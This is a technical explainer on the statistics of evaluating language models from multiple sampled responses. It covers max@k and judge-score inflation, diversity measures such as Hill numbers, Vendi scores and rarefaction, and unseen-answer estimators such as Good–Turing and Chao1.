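The evaluator does not need to list every group. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and call them r₁ to rₙ. The score rᵢ is the highest in a group if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups. Therefore

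estimated max@k = Σ rᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from k to n

Suppose five responses score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs, the 4 is the highest score in one, the 5 in two, the 7 in three and the 9 in four. The estimated best score from two responses is (4 + 10 + 21 + 36) / 10 = 7.1, compared with an average of 5.4 and a top score of 9. Reporting the 9 as the result for two responses would overstate it. The 9 is an estimate for five responses, and a noisy one because there is only one group of five. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as the one for pass@k.

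The estimate is unbiased for the best *score*, which may differ from the quality of the best response. If a judging model's scores contain random errors that follow a bell curve, the highest of k scores will tend to include a positive error. Even when all the responses are equally good, the expected highest score grows with k because of these errors alone.

| Budget k | Expected highest error, in standard deviations |
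|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

For example, if every response deserves 6 out of 10 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 will score about 7.5 and the best of 100 about 8.5. If one company reports the best of 100 and another the best of 10, the first would seem to have a model one point better, even if both use the same model. Drawing a larger pool of responses makes the estimate of max@k steadier but does not remove this inflation.

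Responses usually do differ in quality, so choosing the highest score does find better ones, just not as good as their scores suggest. Let the true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and e, and let m be the expected maximum from the table. Then, relative to an average response,

expected score of the chosen response = m × √(s² + e²)

expected true quality of the chosen response = m × s² / √(s² + e²)

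When s = e = 1, the two formulas differ by a factor of two. On average, the response chosen from a set of 10 scores 2.18 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.09 points above the mean. The truly best response in the set would be 1.54 points above it.

| Budget k | Apparent gain from choosing the top score | Real gain | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
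| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the chosen response again and reporting only the new score. The new score's random error is independent of the error that affected the choice, so on average the new score equals the response's true quality. Averaging several scores for each response before choosing also helps. With four scores each, e falls from 1 to 0.5, and the real gain from 10 responses rises from 1.09 to 1.38.

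Neither method corrects a consistent bias. If a judge scores longer responses higher regardless of quality, it will do so again the second time, and a larger k gives it more long responses to choose from. The evaluator then needs a different kind of judge, such as human readers, to score the chosen responses.

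## Why does measured diversity rise with the number of responses?

Measured diversity rises with the number of responses because a larger set gives rare answers more chances to appear. The model's distribution of answers stays the same, but a small set contains mainly the common ones. The size of the effect depends heavily on the score. A count of different answers can keep growing for hundreds of responses, while the chance that two responses differ does not depend on the size of the set.

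### The expected number of different answers

Suppose an evaluator has already sorted a model's responses into groups of equivalent answers, which is a difficult step in itself. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the expected distinct count adds up each answer's chance of appearing at least once in k independent responses:

expected distinct count = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Each term equals the pass@k of a single problem with success rate pᵢ. Adding the terms is valid even though the answers share the same k responses, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) derives the same formula for ecology, with individual animals or plants in place of responses and species in place of answers.

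Suppose model A gives each of three answers a third of the time. Model B gives one answer 70% of the time and each of thirty others 1% of the time.

| Budget k | Expected distinct count, model A | Expected distinct count, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 31.0 |

Model A has the higher measured diversity with up to five responses, and model B does from six onwards. After k responses, the chance that the next one gives a new answer is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, where pᵢ is the model's probability of giving answer i. After ten responses this chance is 2% for model A, which has almost run out of new answers, and 27% for model B. After 100 responses it is still 11% for model B.

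Both rankings are correct. Someone who reads five suggestions sees slightly more variety from model A, while someone who searches through a hundred sees far more from model B. But it would be wrong to conclude from five responses that model A can produce more distinct answers.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real text. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine rounds and counted the different words it produced. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the retrained model used more different words than the original in all five repetitions. In samples of 8,000 words or more, it used fewer in all five, and at 13,000 words it used 24% fewer. Like model A, the retrained model had a smaller vocabulary but used its words more evenly. For example, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. Successive words in a text are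 not independent draws, so the formula above does not apply exactly, but the cause of the reversal is similar.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, whose rankings stayed largely the same however many answers the researchers collected. On simple questions with many valid answers, the models produced more than 90% of the possible answers with the best prompt. On more open-ended prompts, diversity kept growing as the researchers added responses.

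Some diversity scores fall as the set grows, including a common one, the distinct count divided by the number of responses. For model A, this ratio is 0.52 with five responses, 0.29 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. Dividing by the number of responses therefore does not remove the effect of sample size, and can reverse its direction. The average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour in the set also tends to fall, because each added response may nearly duplicate an existing one.

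### Pairwise diversity

Another approach is to ask how often two responses differ. Two independent responses both give answer i with probability pᵢ², so

chance that two responses differ = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The probability that two responses differ is 0.67 for model A and 0.51 for model B, whatever the number of responses. Model B's thirty rare answers hardly affect this probability, because two responses from model B are both the common answer 49% of the time.

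At k = 2, the average distinct count equals 1 plus the pairwise score, which is the chance that two responses differ, so the two measures always rank models the same way. At larger k they can disagree, because the count measures how many different answers a user can collect from all k responses, while the pairwise score still measures how often a user who asks twice gets something new.

The evaluator estimates the pairwise score as the share of pairs in the pool that differ. If five responses contain one answer twice, another twice and a third once, two of the ten pairs match, so the estimate is 0.8. This estimate is unbiased for any pool of two or more responses, because each pair consists of two independent responses. For the same reason, the average distance between pairs is unbiased when the evaluator measures difference on a scale rather than as yes or no.

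The plug-in estimate replaces each pᵢ with its observed share, which gives 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64 in this example. *Diversity in Biology* (Xu, Böttcher and Chou, 2019) describes the difference between the two estimates as drawing with or without replacement. With replacement, the evaluator can draw the same response twice, which always counts as a match. The expected value of the plug-in estimate is therefore (1 − 1/n) times the true score, so for model A it averages 0.53 with five responses, 0.60 with ten and 0.66 with a hundred. Measured diversity rises with n on average even though the true score is constant.

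Extra responses do make the unbiased estimate steadier. The statistician Edward Simpson published both the estimate and a formula for its variance in 1949. For a single prompt, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Pool size n | Standard error, model A (true score 0.67) | Standard error, model B (true score 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

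With five responses to one prompt, the difference between the two models is too small to detect reliably. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error, as it does for average quality.

Simpson's variance formula uses the true probabilities, which the evaluator does not know. Tiffeau-Mayer (2024), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, shows that substituting observed shares gives a biased result in small samples, and derives an unbiased estimator that uses counts of matching pairs and triples. In data on plants at 20 sites in Dutch dune meadows, error bars from the new estimator did not overlap for 44% of pairs of sites, compared with 29% for a widely used resampling method that overestimates the variance.

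Even the unbiased estimates are very noisy when matches are rare. If a model has S equally likely answers, an evaluator needs about √(2S) responses to expect one matching pair, which is about 45 responses for 1,000 answers. Ten different responses to an open-ended prompt are therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a hundred possible answers or a million.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists face the same choice between counting species and measuring how evenly individuals are spread among them. According to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), they defined dozens of diversity measures before a growing consensus formed around Hill numbers, a family that includes the count and the pairwise score as special cases. The Hill number of order q is

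D(q) = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q controls how much weight common answers get. At q = 0, every answer with a positive probability adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the total number of such answers. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy. At q = 2, the result is 1/Σᵢ pᵢ², the reciprocal of the chance that two responses match. As q grows without limit, the result approaches the reciprocal of the most common answer's share.

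| Order q | What the Hill number reflects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All answers, however rare | 3 | 31 |
| 1 | Answers in proportion to how common they are | 3 | 5.11 |
| 2 | Mostly the dominant answers | 3 | 2.03 |
| Infinite | Only the most common answer | 3 | 1.43 |

Each value is an effective number, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same score. At order 2, model B is as diverse as a model that chooses evenly between about two answers. Effective numbers are easier to interpret than raw entropy because doubling the number of equally common answers doubles the score.

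A diversity profile plots the Hill number against q. Chiu and Chao (2016) explain in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that if two profiles do not cross, one community is unambiguously more diverse. If they cross, the ranking depends on q. The profiles of models A and B cross at a q of about 1.4. In Srivastava's experiment, the retrained model had 24% fewer different words at 13,000 words, but its Hill number of order 2 was almost twice as high.

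Raising the budget k affects the distinct count much as lowering the order affects a Hill number: it gives rare answers more influence on the comparison between models. At k = 2, the count ranks models by their order-2 Hill number, and as k grows without limit, it ranks them by their order-0 Hill number.

Some measures in the family are much easier to estimate than others. The expected value of any statistic calculated from n independent responses is a polynomial of degree at most n in the answer probabilities. The sum Σᵢ pᵢ² is such a polynomial, so two responses are enough for an unbiased estimate, and three are enough for Σᵢ pᵢ³, which the evaluator estimates from matching triples. The expected distinct count at budget k is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimate needs at least k responses. Entropy contains a logarithm, and the total number of answers jumps by one when a probability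 rises above zero. Neither is a polynomial, so no finite pool gives an unbiased estimate of either without further assumptions. Estimating the answers that have not appeared requires other methods, such as Good–Turing and Chao1.

At order 2, the match probability has an unbiased estimate, but converting that estimate into an effective number reintroduces a small bias. Srivastava makes the same point about taking its logarithm. In the extreme case, a pool with no matching pair has an estimated match probability of zero, so its effective number is infinite. An evaluator with many prompts can avoid this by averaging the match probabilities across prompts before taking the reciprocal.

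### Why entropy comes out too low

The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average because entropy, like pass@k, is a concave function of the probabilities. In the extreme case of a single response, the estimate is always zero.

For a model with r possible answers and a large pool of n responses, the shortfall is approximately

true entropy − average plug-in entropy ≈ (r − 1) / (2n)

George Miller and G. P. Basharin derived this result in the 1950s. At 100 responses, the shortfall is about 0.01 with three answers and about 0.15 with 31 answers. The next table gives the exact average of the plug-in entropy for models A and B, with its exponential in brackets.

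| Pool size n | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 (2.35) | 0.69 (2.00) |
| 10 | 0.99 (2.69) | 0.91 (2.48) |
| 100 | 1.09 (2.97) | 1.46 (4.30) |
| Unlimited | 1.10 (3.00) | 1.63 (5.11) |

Model A seems more diverse when entropy is estimated from ten responses, although model B has the higher entropy. This ranking is an error, because a model's entropy does not depend on the number of responses. The reversal for distinct counts is different. The expected number of different answers in ten responses is a real property of each model, and model A does offer more variety to someone who reads five.

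Adding (r − 1)/(2n) to the estimate works well for model A. At ten responses it raises the average from 0.99 to 1.09, close to the true 1.10. It works badly for model B, whose true shortfall at ten responses is 0.72. With all 31 answers in the formula, the correction is 1.5, about twice the shortfall, because the formula assumes that n is large compared with r. An evaluator would not know that there are 31 answers, and using the number seen in the pool, about four, gives a correction of only 0.14. The correction is therefore least reliable for models with many rare answers, where the bias is greatest.

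### The Vendi score

Sorting responses into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two responses are equivalent. The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2023, uses degrees of similarity instead. A kernel, or similarity function, gives each pair of responses a value, usually between 0 and 1, and gives each response a similarity of 1 with itself. The evaluator puts these values in an n × n table K and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

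Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The Vendi score is 1 if the responses are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common, and 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5. If every similarity in a larger set is either 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are the observed shares of the groups, and the score is the plug-in estimate of the order-1 Hill number, so it has the same downward bias.

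*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as independent samples are added. This logarithm is the entropy of a matrix computed from the responses, and the proof uses an equivalent form of the matrix whose size does not depend on the number of responses. If one of n + 1 responses is left out at random, the matrix for the remaining n equals, on average, the matrix for the full set. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the full set is at least as high as the average entropy of the smaller sets. Each smaller set is also an ordinary set of n independent responses, so the expected entropy with n + 1 responses is at least as high as with n.

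The result holds only on average. Three completely different responses have a Vendi score of 3, and adding an exact copy of one of them lowers it to 2.83.

Farnia and colleagues also prove that the score from one large set is usually close to the average score for sets of the same size. That average can still be far below the score the model would get with unlimited samples. A narrow confidence interval from repeated evaluations therefore shows that the score is steady, but not that it is close to the model's true diversity.

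To measure the bias against a known answer, the researchers drew samples from sets of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 equally likely values. The estimated effective number rose with the number of samples, n, and the gap between the estimate and the true number was larger for the larger sets. For 16,384 values, the estimate was still more than a third too low at 20,000 samples.

They then tested three collections of real images: ImageNet (many kinds of object), FFHQ (faces) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes). A separate model converted each image into a list of numbers, and a Gaussian kernel measured the similarity between these lists. On all three collections, the Vendi score was still rising substantially at 20,000 images. Exact calculation is impractical much beyond that size, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of images. These sets are much larger than the usual set of responses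 to one prompt, and the score here measures variety across a whole collection.

Images from standard generators had lower Vendi scores than real images at every sample size tested. Each comparison used equal numbers of images, which is much fairer than comparing, say, 5,000 generated images with 20,000 real ones. Farnia and colleagues suggest that a similar bias might affect training, because a finite training set contains less variety than its source. They found that the image generator StyleGAN-XL produced more diverse images when trained on a million ImageNet images than on 100,000. This fits their explanation, but larger training sets could improve a generator for other reasons too.

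### Scores that settle sooner

How quickly the Vendi score settles depends on the kernel. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, compared two kernels on ImageNet. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, the score had almost settled at 5,000 images. It could never exceed 768, because each list had 768 numbers and the kernel matrix could therefore have at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues. A Gaussian kernel has no such limit, and its score was still growing at 20,000 images.

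Ospanov and Farnia propose the truncated Vendi score as a remedy. The evaluator keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds an equal share of the discarded total to each so that they still sum to 1, and takes the exponential of the entropy as before. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and t is 2, the discarded total is 0.2 and the two remaining eigenvalues become 0.6 and 0.4. The truncated score is 1.96, compared with 3.22 for the full set.

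A number of samples proportional to t is provably enough for the truncated Vendi score to approach its long-run value, whatever the kernel. In experiments with t = 10,000, the score settled shortly after 10,000 samples. However, its long-run value is not the full Vendi score, and it can never exceed t. Evaluators who choose different values of t get different scores, so a report has to state t.

Another option is the order-2 version, called the RKE score (Rényi kernel entropy). It is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each sample paired with itself. Ospanov and Farnia prove that it approaches its long-run value for every kernel, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In their ImageNet tests, it had nearly stopped changing before 10,000 images. Like the order-2 Hill number, it gives little weight to rare kinds of output. For one set of images from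 BigGAN, an image generator, Farnia and colleagues report a Vendi score of 886 and an RKE score of 33. Both are effective numbers for the same images, so a diversity score is hard to interpret without knowing its order.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) also applies the Vendi score to language models, scoring several responses to each question together and averaging the scores across questions. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, generally produced more varied responses than their instruction-tuned versions. Much of the variety came from incorrect responses. A fair comparison of correct and incorrect responses needs groups of equal size, because a larger group tends to get a higher score.

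### Comparing sets of equal size

Ecologists use rarefaction to compare samples of different sizes by first reducing the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Shimadzu traces the method to a study of seabed animals by Howard Sanders.

For a distinct count, an evaluator can average over every possible subset of k responses without drawing any of them. If answer i appears nᵢ times among n responses, the average count is

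rarefied distinct count = Σᵢ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

This applies the group-counting estimate of pass@k to each answer and adds up the results. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the expected number of distinct answers in k responses, for any k up to n. Suppose ten responses contain one answer seven times and three other answers once each. A random subset of five always includes the common answer and includes each rare one half the time, so the rarefied count is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. An evaluator could compare this with the count from another model's five responses. Comparing the full count of 4 would be unfair because it comes from ten responses.

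Calculating the rarefied count for every k from 1 to n gives a rarefaction curve. Comparing two models' curves shows whether their ranking changes within the range of the data, which a single comparison at the smallest sample size cannot show. With 100 responses from each model, the curves for models A and B would typically cross near k = 6.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the entropy of word use in runs of different lengths using rarefaction, which samples the same number of words for each run. This greatly reduced the dependence on length but did not remove it. One likely reason is that the method sampled with replacement from probabilities estimated from the 200 most common words in each run. Shorter runs give poorer estimates, and sampling equal numbers of words does not correct them. Drawing actual words from each run without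 replacement would avoid the problem if the words were independent.

Equal sizes may still not give a fair comparison of the models' full ranges. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, point out that a sample may capture nearly everything a less diverse model produces but miss much of what a more diverse one produces. They instead reduce each sample until all are equally complete. Their measure of completeness is the probability that the next item will be of a kind already seen, which is 1 minus the missing mass. (Ecologists call this coverage, but it differs from answer coverage, the share of valid answers found.)

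This makes a large difference for models A and B. Five responses from model A bring the expected completeness to 87%, and model B needs about 82 responses to reach the same level. At 87% completeness, the expected distinct counts are 2.6 for model A and 17.8 for model B, although model A's count was slightly higher with five responses each.

Wright and colleagues applied this method to factual claims in 1.7 million responses from 27 language models and systems on 155 topics, measuring diversity with the order-1 Hill number. Diversity had generally risen over about three years of model releases, and smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. Every system's claims were less diverse than those in 40 web pages from Google for each topic. The web pages were usually a less complete sample than the models' responses, so the true gap was probably larger.

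Shimadzu warns that equal-size and equal-completeness comparisons can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same data. If users will read ten responses, comparing ten from each model is appropriate, even if ten capture much less of one model's range. Equal completeness is better for comparing the models' underlying ranges, but estimated completeness depends heavily on answers that appeared only once or twice.

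### A rarefaction study with 150 responses

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) used rarefaction to measure how quickly different prompting methods produce varied ideas. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 creative prompts asking for short stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, or slogans. They collected 150 responses for each combination of model, prompt and method. They then repeatedly drew subsets of every size from 1 to 150, without replacement, and calculated two diversity scores for each.

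The first score, the average distance in meaning between pairs of responses, settled almost at once, and the remaining information was in the differences between methods. The score settles because its average over all subsets of a given size, from two upwards, equals its value for the full pool. A rarefaction curve for this score therefore adds nothing to the full-pool value.

The second score was entropy. Software sorted the responses to each prompt into clusters by meaning, and the score measured how evenly a subset was spread over them. The score rose as the subsets grew. The researchers recorded how many responses each method needed to match the entropy of all 150 responses from the baseline, which asked only for a novel and appropriate response.

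| Method | Responses needed to match the baseline's 150 |
|---|---|
| Plan five broad directions, then ask for responses in each that stand out | 7.4 |
| Ask each response to stand out from others the model might give | 17.9 |
| Show three representative earlier responses and ask for something different | 23.6 |

Methods that showed the model its own earlier response, sometimes with one or two others, needed slightly fewer, between 6.6 and 7.2, but they required a first round of 150 responses to produce the second. With GPT-5.4, the version that showed three earlier responses used 3.7 times as many tokens as the baseline, while planning five directions used 1.6 times as many. The average pairwise distance was almost the same for both.

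Seven responses can have at most the entropy of seven equally used regions. The baseline's 150 responses were therefore spread, on average, no more widely than if they had used about seven regions equally. Most of the later responses fell in regions that earlier ones had already reached, so drawing more responses from the same prompt was a slow way to find new kinds of idea.

The curves may understate the planned method's diversity when there are few responses. The method produced 30 responses in each of five directions. A user who wanted only five responses could ask for one in each direction, but a random subset of five from the full pool covers only 3.4 directions on average. Random subsets of a large pool therefore don't show what a method that deliberately spreads its responses would do with a small number. The scores also depend on the software that measured meaning and formed the clusters,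 and the researchers did not test whether people would find the wider range of ideas more useful.

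## What can be inferred about responses that were never drawn?

A pool of responses gives a usable estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next response will be of a kind not yet seen. It gives only a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, because a thousand rare kinds and a million rarer ones can have the same total probability and look the same in a small pool.

### The Good–Turing estimate

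Suppose an evaluator has sorted n responses to one prompt into groups of equivalent answers. Let f₁ be the number of answers that appeared exactly once, known as singletons, and f₂ the number that appeared exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

This works because the responses are independent, so one set aside at random is equivalent to a new response drawn after the other n − 1. Its answer is absent from the others only if it is a singleton, and the chance of picking a singleton is f₁/n.

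*Forking* (2026) shows that, for any distribution of answers, the expected missing mass after n responses is exactly the expected number of answers that appear once in n + 1 responses, divided by n + 1. An answer with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 responses with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all answers and dividing by n + 1 gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is the expected missing mass after n responses.

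The estimate from n responses therefore matches, on average, the missing mass of a pool of n − 1, which makes it slightly too high for the evaluator's pool of n. The excess is at most 1/n, and usually much less. For the earlier model B, which gives one answer 70% of the time and thirty others 1% each, the missing mass after ten responses averages 0.271 and the Good–Turing estimate averages 0.274. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes a version that removes nearly all of this bias by subtracting f₂ / C(n, 2), adding f₃ / C(n, 3) and so on.

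Chance variation matters far more. For model B, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14 with ten responses and 0.03 with a hundred. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a general guarantee. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

| Pool size n | Largest error with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 |
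| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for fewer than 28 responses. It holds for every possible distribution, and typical errors are much smaller than its bound. But *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a result that the mean squared error for the least favourable distribution is at least about 0.608/n when n is large. With 100 responses, that corresponds to a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.08.

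Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to a model's training data rather than to its responses. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model trained on it, before any later training to reduce such errors, to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions.

### Chao1 and the number of missing kinds

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of kinds as

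distinct count + f₁² / (2f₂)

*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) derives the lower bound on the number of unseen kinds from Good–Turing estimates. The unseen kinds have a total probability of about f₁/n, and a kind seen exactly once has an estimated probability of 2f₂/(n × f₁). An unseen kind should be no more common than one seen once, so the number of unseen kinds is smallest when they are all equally as common as a kind seen once. Dividing f₁/n by 2f₂/(n × f₁) gives this minimum, f₁²/(2f₂).

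Chao1 is a lower bound because the unseen kinds may be much rarer than the rare kinds already seen, but it can be accurate when they are not. For 100 responses from model B, the expected values are 20.0 different answers, f₁ = 11.1 and f₂ = 5.5. These give the correct total of 31, because the answers model B has not yet given are exactly as common as the rare ones it has given. The bound holds only on average, so the estimate from a single pool can still be too high. The formula also fails if no answer appeared exactly twice.

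Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* in which the unseen answers are much rarer. They asked an open-weight language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Eight responses named Saudi Arabia, two each named Iran and Kuwait, and one each named Russia, Qatar and Iraq. Because three answers appeared only once, Good–Turing estimates a missing mass of 3/15 = 0.20. With two answers seen twice, Chao1 estimates 6 + 9/4 = 8.25 distinct answers in total.

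The researchers assume a true missing mass of 0.21, made up of 21 unseen answers with a probability of 0.01 each. The Good–Turing estimate is off by 0.01, while Chao1 estimates about 8 distinct answers in total when there are 27. Chao1 in effect gives each unseen answer a probability of 0.089, about nine times the assumed value.

The researchers chose these true values rather than measuring them. They set Saudi Arabia's probability at 0.22, for example, and a model with that probability would name it eight or more times in 15 responses less than 1% of the time. The close match for the missing mass is partly luck, since the estimate varies considerably between pools of 15. But the gap in the number of kinds does not depend on luck. If the 0.21 were spread over 21,000 answers, both estimates would stay about the same, and Chao1 would be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

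An evaluator can still use Chao1 to put an upper bound on the share of kinds already observed, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) notes when applying the method to collections of music. The pool contains six of an estimated 8.25 kinds, or 73%, so the evaluator should report that it contains at most about 73% of the model's kinds of answer, though the share under the assumed truth is 22%.

### Why small samples cannot count rare kinds

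Haegeman and colleagues argue that no estimator can solve this problem from the sample alone. They study microbial communities, which contain far more species than any sample reveals, but the argument applies to any independent draws.

Suppose the sample has M members, and consider a kind with probability p much smaller than 1/M. It appears in a sample of m ≤ M members with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is almost exactly m × p, and it almost never appears twice. Adding up all such rare kinds gives

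expected number of rare kinds in the sample ≈ m × (total probability of the rare kinds)

The formula contains the total probability of the rare kinds but not their number. Replacing each rare kind with a thousand kinds that are each a thousand times rarer therefore leaves the expected count unchanged at every sample size up to M. An estimator that uses only the sample cannot detect the difference.

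Haegeman and colleagues call a kind rare if its probability is below 1/(50M), where M is the number of responses, so with 15 responses the threshold is 1 in 750. A model that spreads 21% of its responses evenly over 1,000 rare answers would repeat one of them in about 0.5% of pools of 15. Its other pools would look the same as those from a model that spreads the 21% over a million rare answers.

They demonstrate this with a soil sample from Brazil that contained 26,079 bacteria of 2,880 species. They constructed three communities with 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species, and gave the rare species 0.5% of the total in each. All three reproduced the rarefaction curve of the real sample.

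Ranking communities by their number of species is also unreliable. The researchers simulated samples of 20,000 from three artificial communities.

| Community | True number of species | Species in the sample | Chao1 estimate | Order-1 Hill number | Order-2 Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50,000 | 4,800 | 15,000 | 640 | 35 |
| C2 | 200,000 | 2,400 | 8,300 | 100 | 11 |
| C3 | 1,000,000 | 690 | 1,800 | 15 | 4.5 |

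C3 has 20 times as many species as C1, but the Chao1 estimate for C1 is about eight times the estimate for C3, because most of C3's species are too rare to appear in the sample. Estimates of the order-1 and order-2 Hill numbers, which give less weight to rare species, rank the communities correctly. Haegeman and colleagues recommend comparing communities by those numbers instead of by species count.

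Assuming a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, produces a precise estimate. But the precision comes from the assumption, which the sample cannot confirm for the rare kinds. Forecasts of pass@k for k larger than the pool size have the same weakness.

The number of microbial species has an upper limit, because each species must have at least one member and the total number of microbes is finite. A language model's answers have no comparable minimum probability. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses unseen-species methods to estimate how many different outputs, such as theorems, a model could produce in response to an open-ended prompt. Any such total depends on assumptions about the rarest outputs. A forecast of how many new outputs will appear in a stated number of further responses is much more reliable.

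### Forecasting the next few responses

The Good–Toulmin estimate, from 1956, gives the number of new kinds that t × n further responses would add:

new kinds ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

The estimate works well for t up to 1, that is, for at most doubling the pool. Beyond that, the growing powers of t magnify small chance differences in the counts. For five more responses to the oil question, t is 1/3 and the estimate is 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78 new answers. Under the assumed true probabilities, the expected number is 21 × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 1.03. It would be 1.05 if the same total probability of 0.21 were spread over 21,000 answers, so the unknown number of rare answers hardly affects a short forecast.

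The Good–Turing and Good–Toulmin estimates both depend on singletons, so one extra singleton in a small pool can change them substantially. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that grows with a quantity they call fragility. For the missing mass, fragility is the total probability of the singletons divided by that of all observed kinds. They approximate these probabilities by fitting a standard long-tailed curve to the counts. The correction converts the Good–Turing estimate to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), and multiplies it by α / (1 + α), where α = 100 × exp(−fragility). This moves the estimate towards 0.5, which they regard as the least committed value.

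With these constants, the correction is tiny. Fragility is always between 0 and 1, so the multiplier is between 0.974 and 0.990, and an estimate of 0.20 can only rise to between 0.202 and 0.206. For the oil question, it becomes 0.2037, which is closer to the assumed 0.21. If the assumed value had been 0.19, the correction would have made the estimate worse.

The researchers tested the method in 360 experiments on artificial distributions, the words of Shakespeare and a large collection of words from Google. The score combined the average error with its variability, and lower was better. On one family of long-tailed distributions, the corrected estimate scored 0.271 with 25 draws, against 0.272 for plain Good–Turing, and 0.121 against 0.122 with 100 draws. On another family, Good–Turing often scored better by a similar margin. The gain in estimating the missing mass is therefore close to zero.

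The method was much better than Chao1 at predicting how many new kinds would appear in 3% to 10% more draws, but Chao1 estimates the total number of missing kinds, so it was tested on a quantity it isn't meant to predict. In the oil example, the researchers report a nearly perfect forecast of 1.018 new answers in five more responses. Their calculation starts from a Good–Toulmin value of 1.000, which leaves out the f₂ term of their own formula. Including that term changes the corrected forecast to 0.80. None of the 360 experiments used language-model responses.

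### Semantic entropy from about ten responses

Entropy depends on both the missing mass and how it is divided, so it is harder to correct than the missing mass alone. This matters for semantic entropy, a popular way to detect unreliable answers from language models. The evaluator samples several responses to a question, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. High entropy means the answers disagree, a sign that any one of them may be wrong. McCabe and Huang report that such methods typically use only about ten responses, because generating and comparing them takes a lot of computation.

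The plug-in entropy of ten responses cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30. If a model's responses have 50 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.91, and ten responses all differ in meaning 38% of the time. The estimate is then 2.30, the same as for ten distinct meanings drawn from a model with a million.

At the other extreme, ten identical responses give an entropy of zero. A model that gives a second answer 20% of the time has a true entropy of 0.50, yet its ten responses will all agree in 11% of pools. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is also zero for these pools, because they contain no singletons. The upper bound for behaviour that never appeared is more informative. After ten identical responses, the probability of some other answer could still be as high as 26%.

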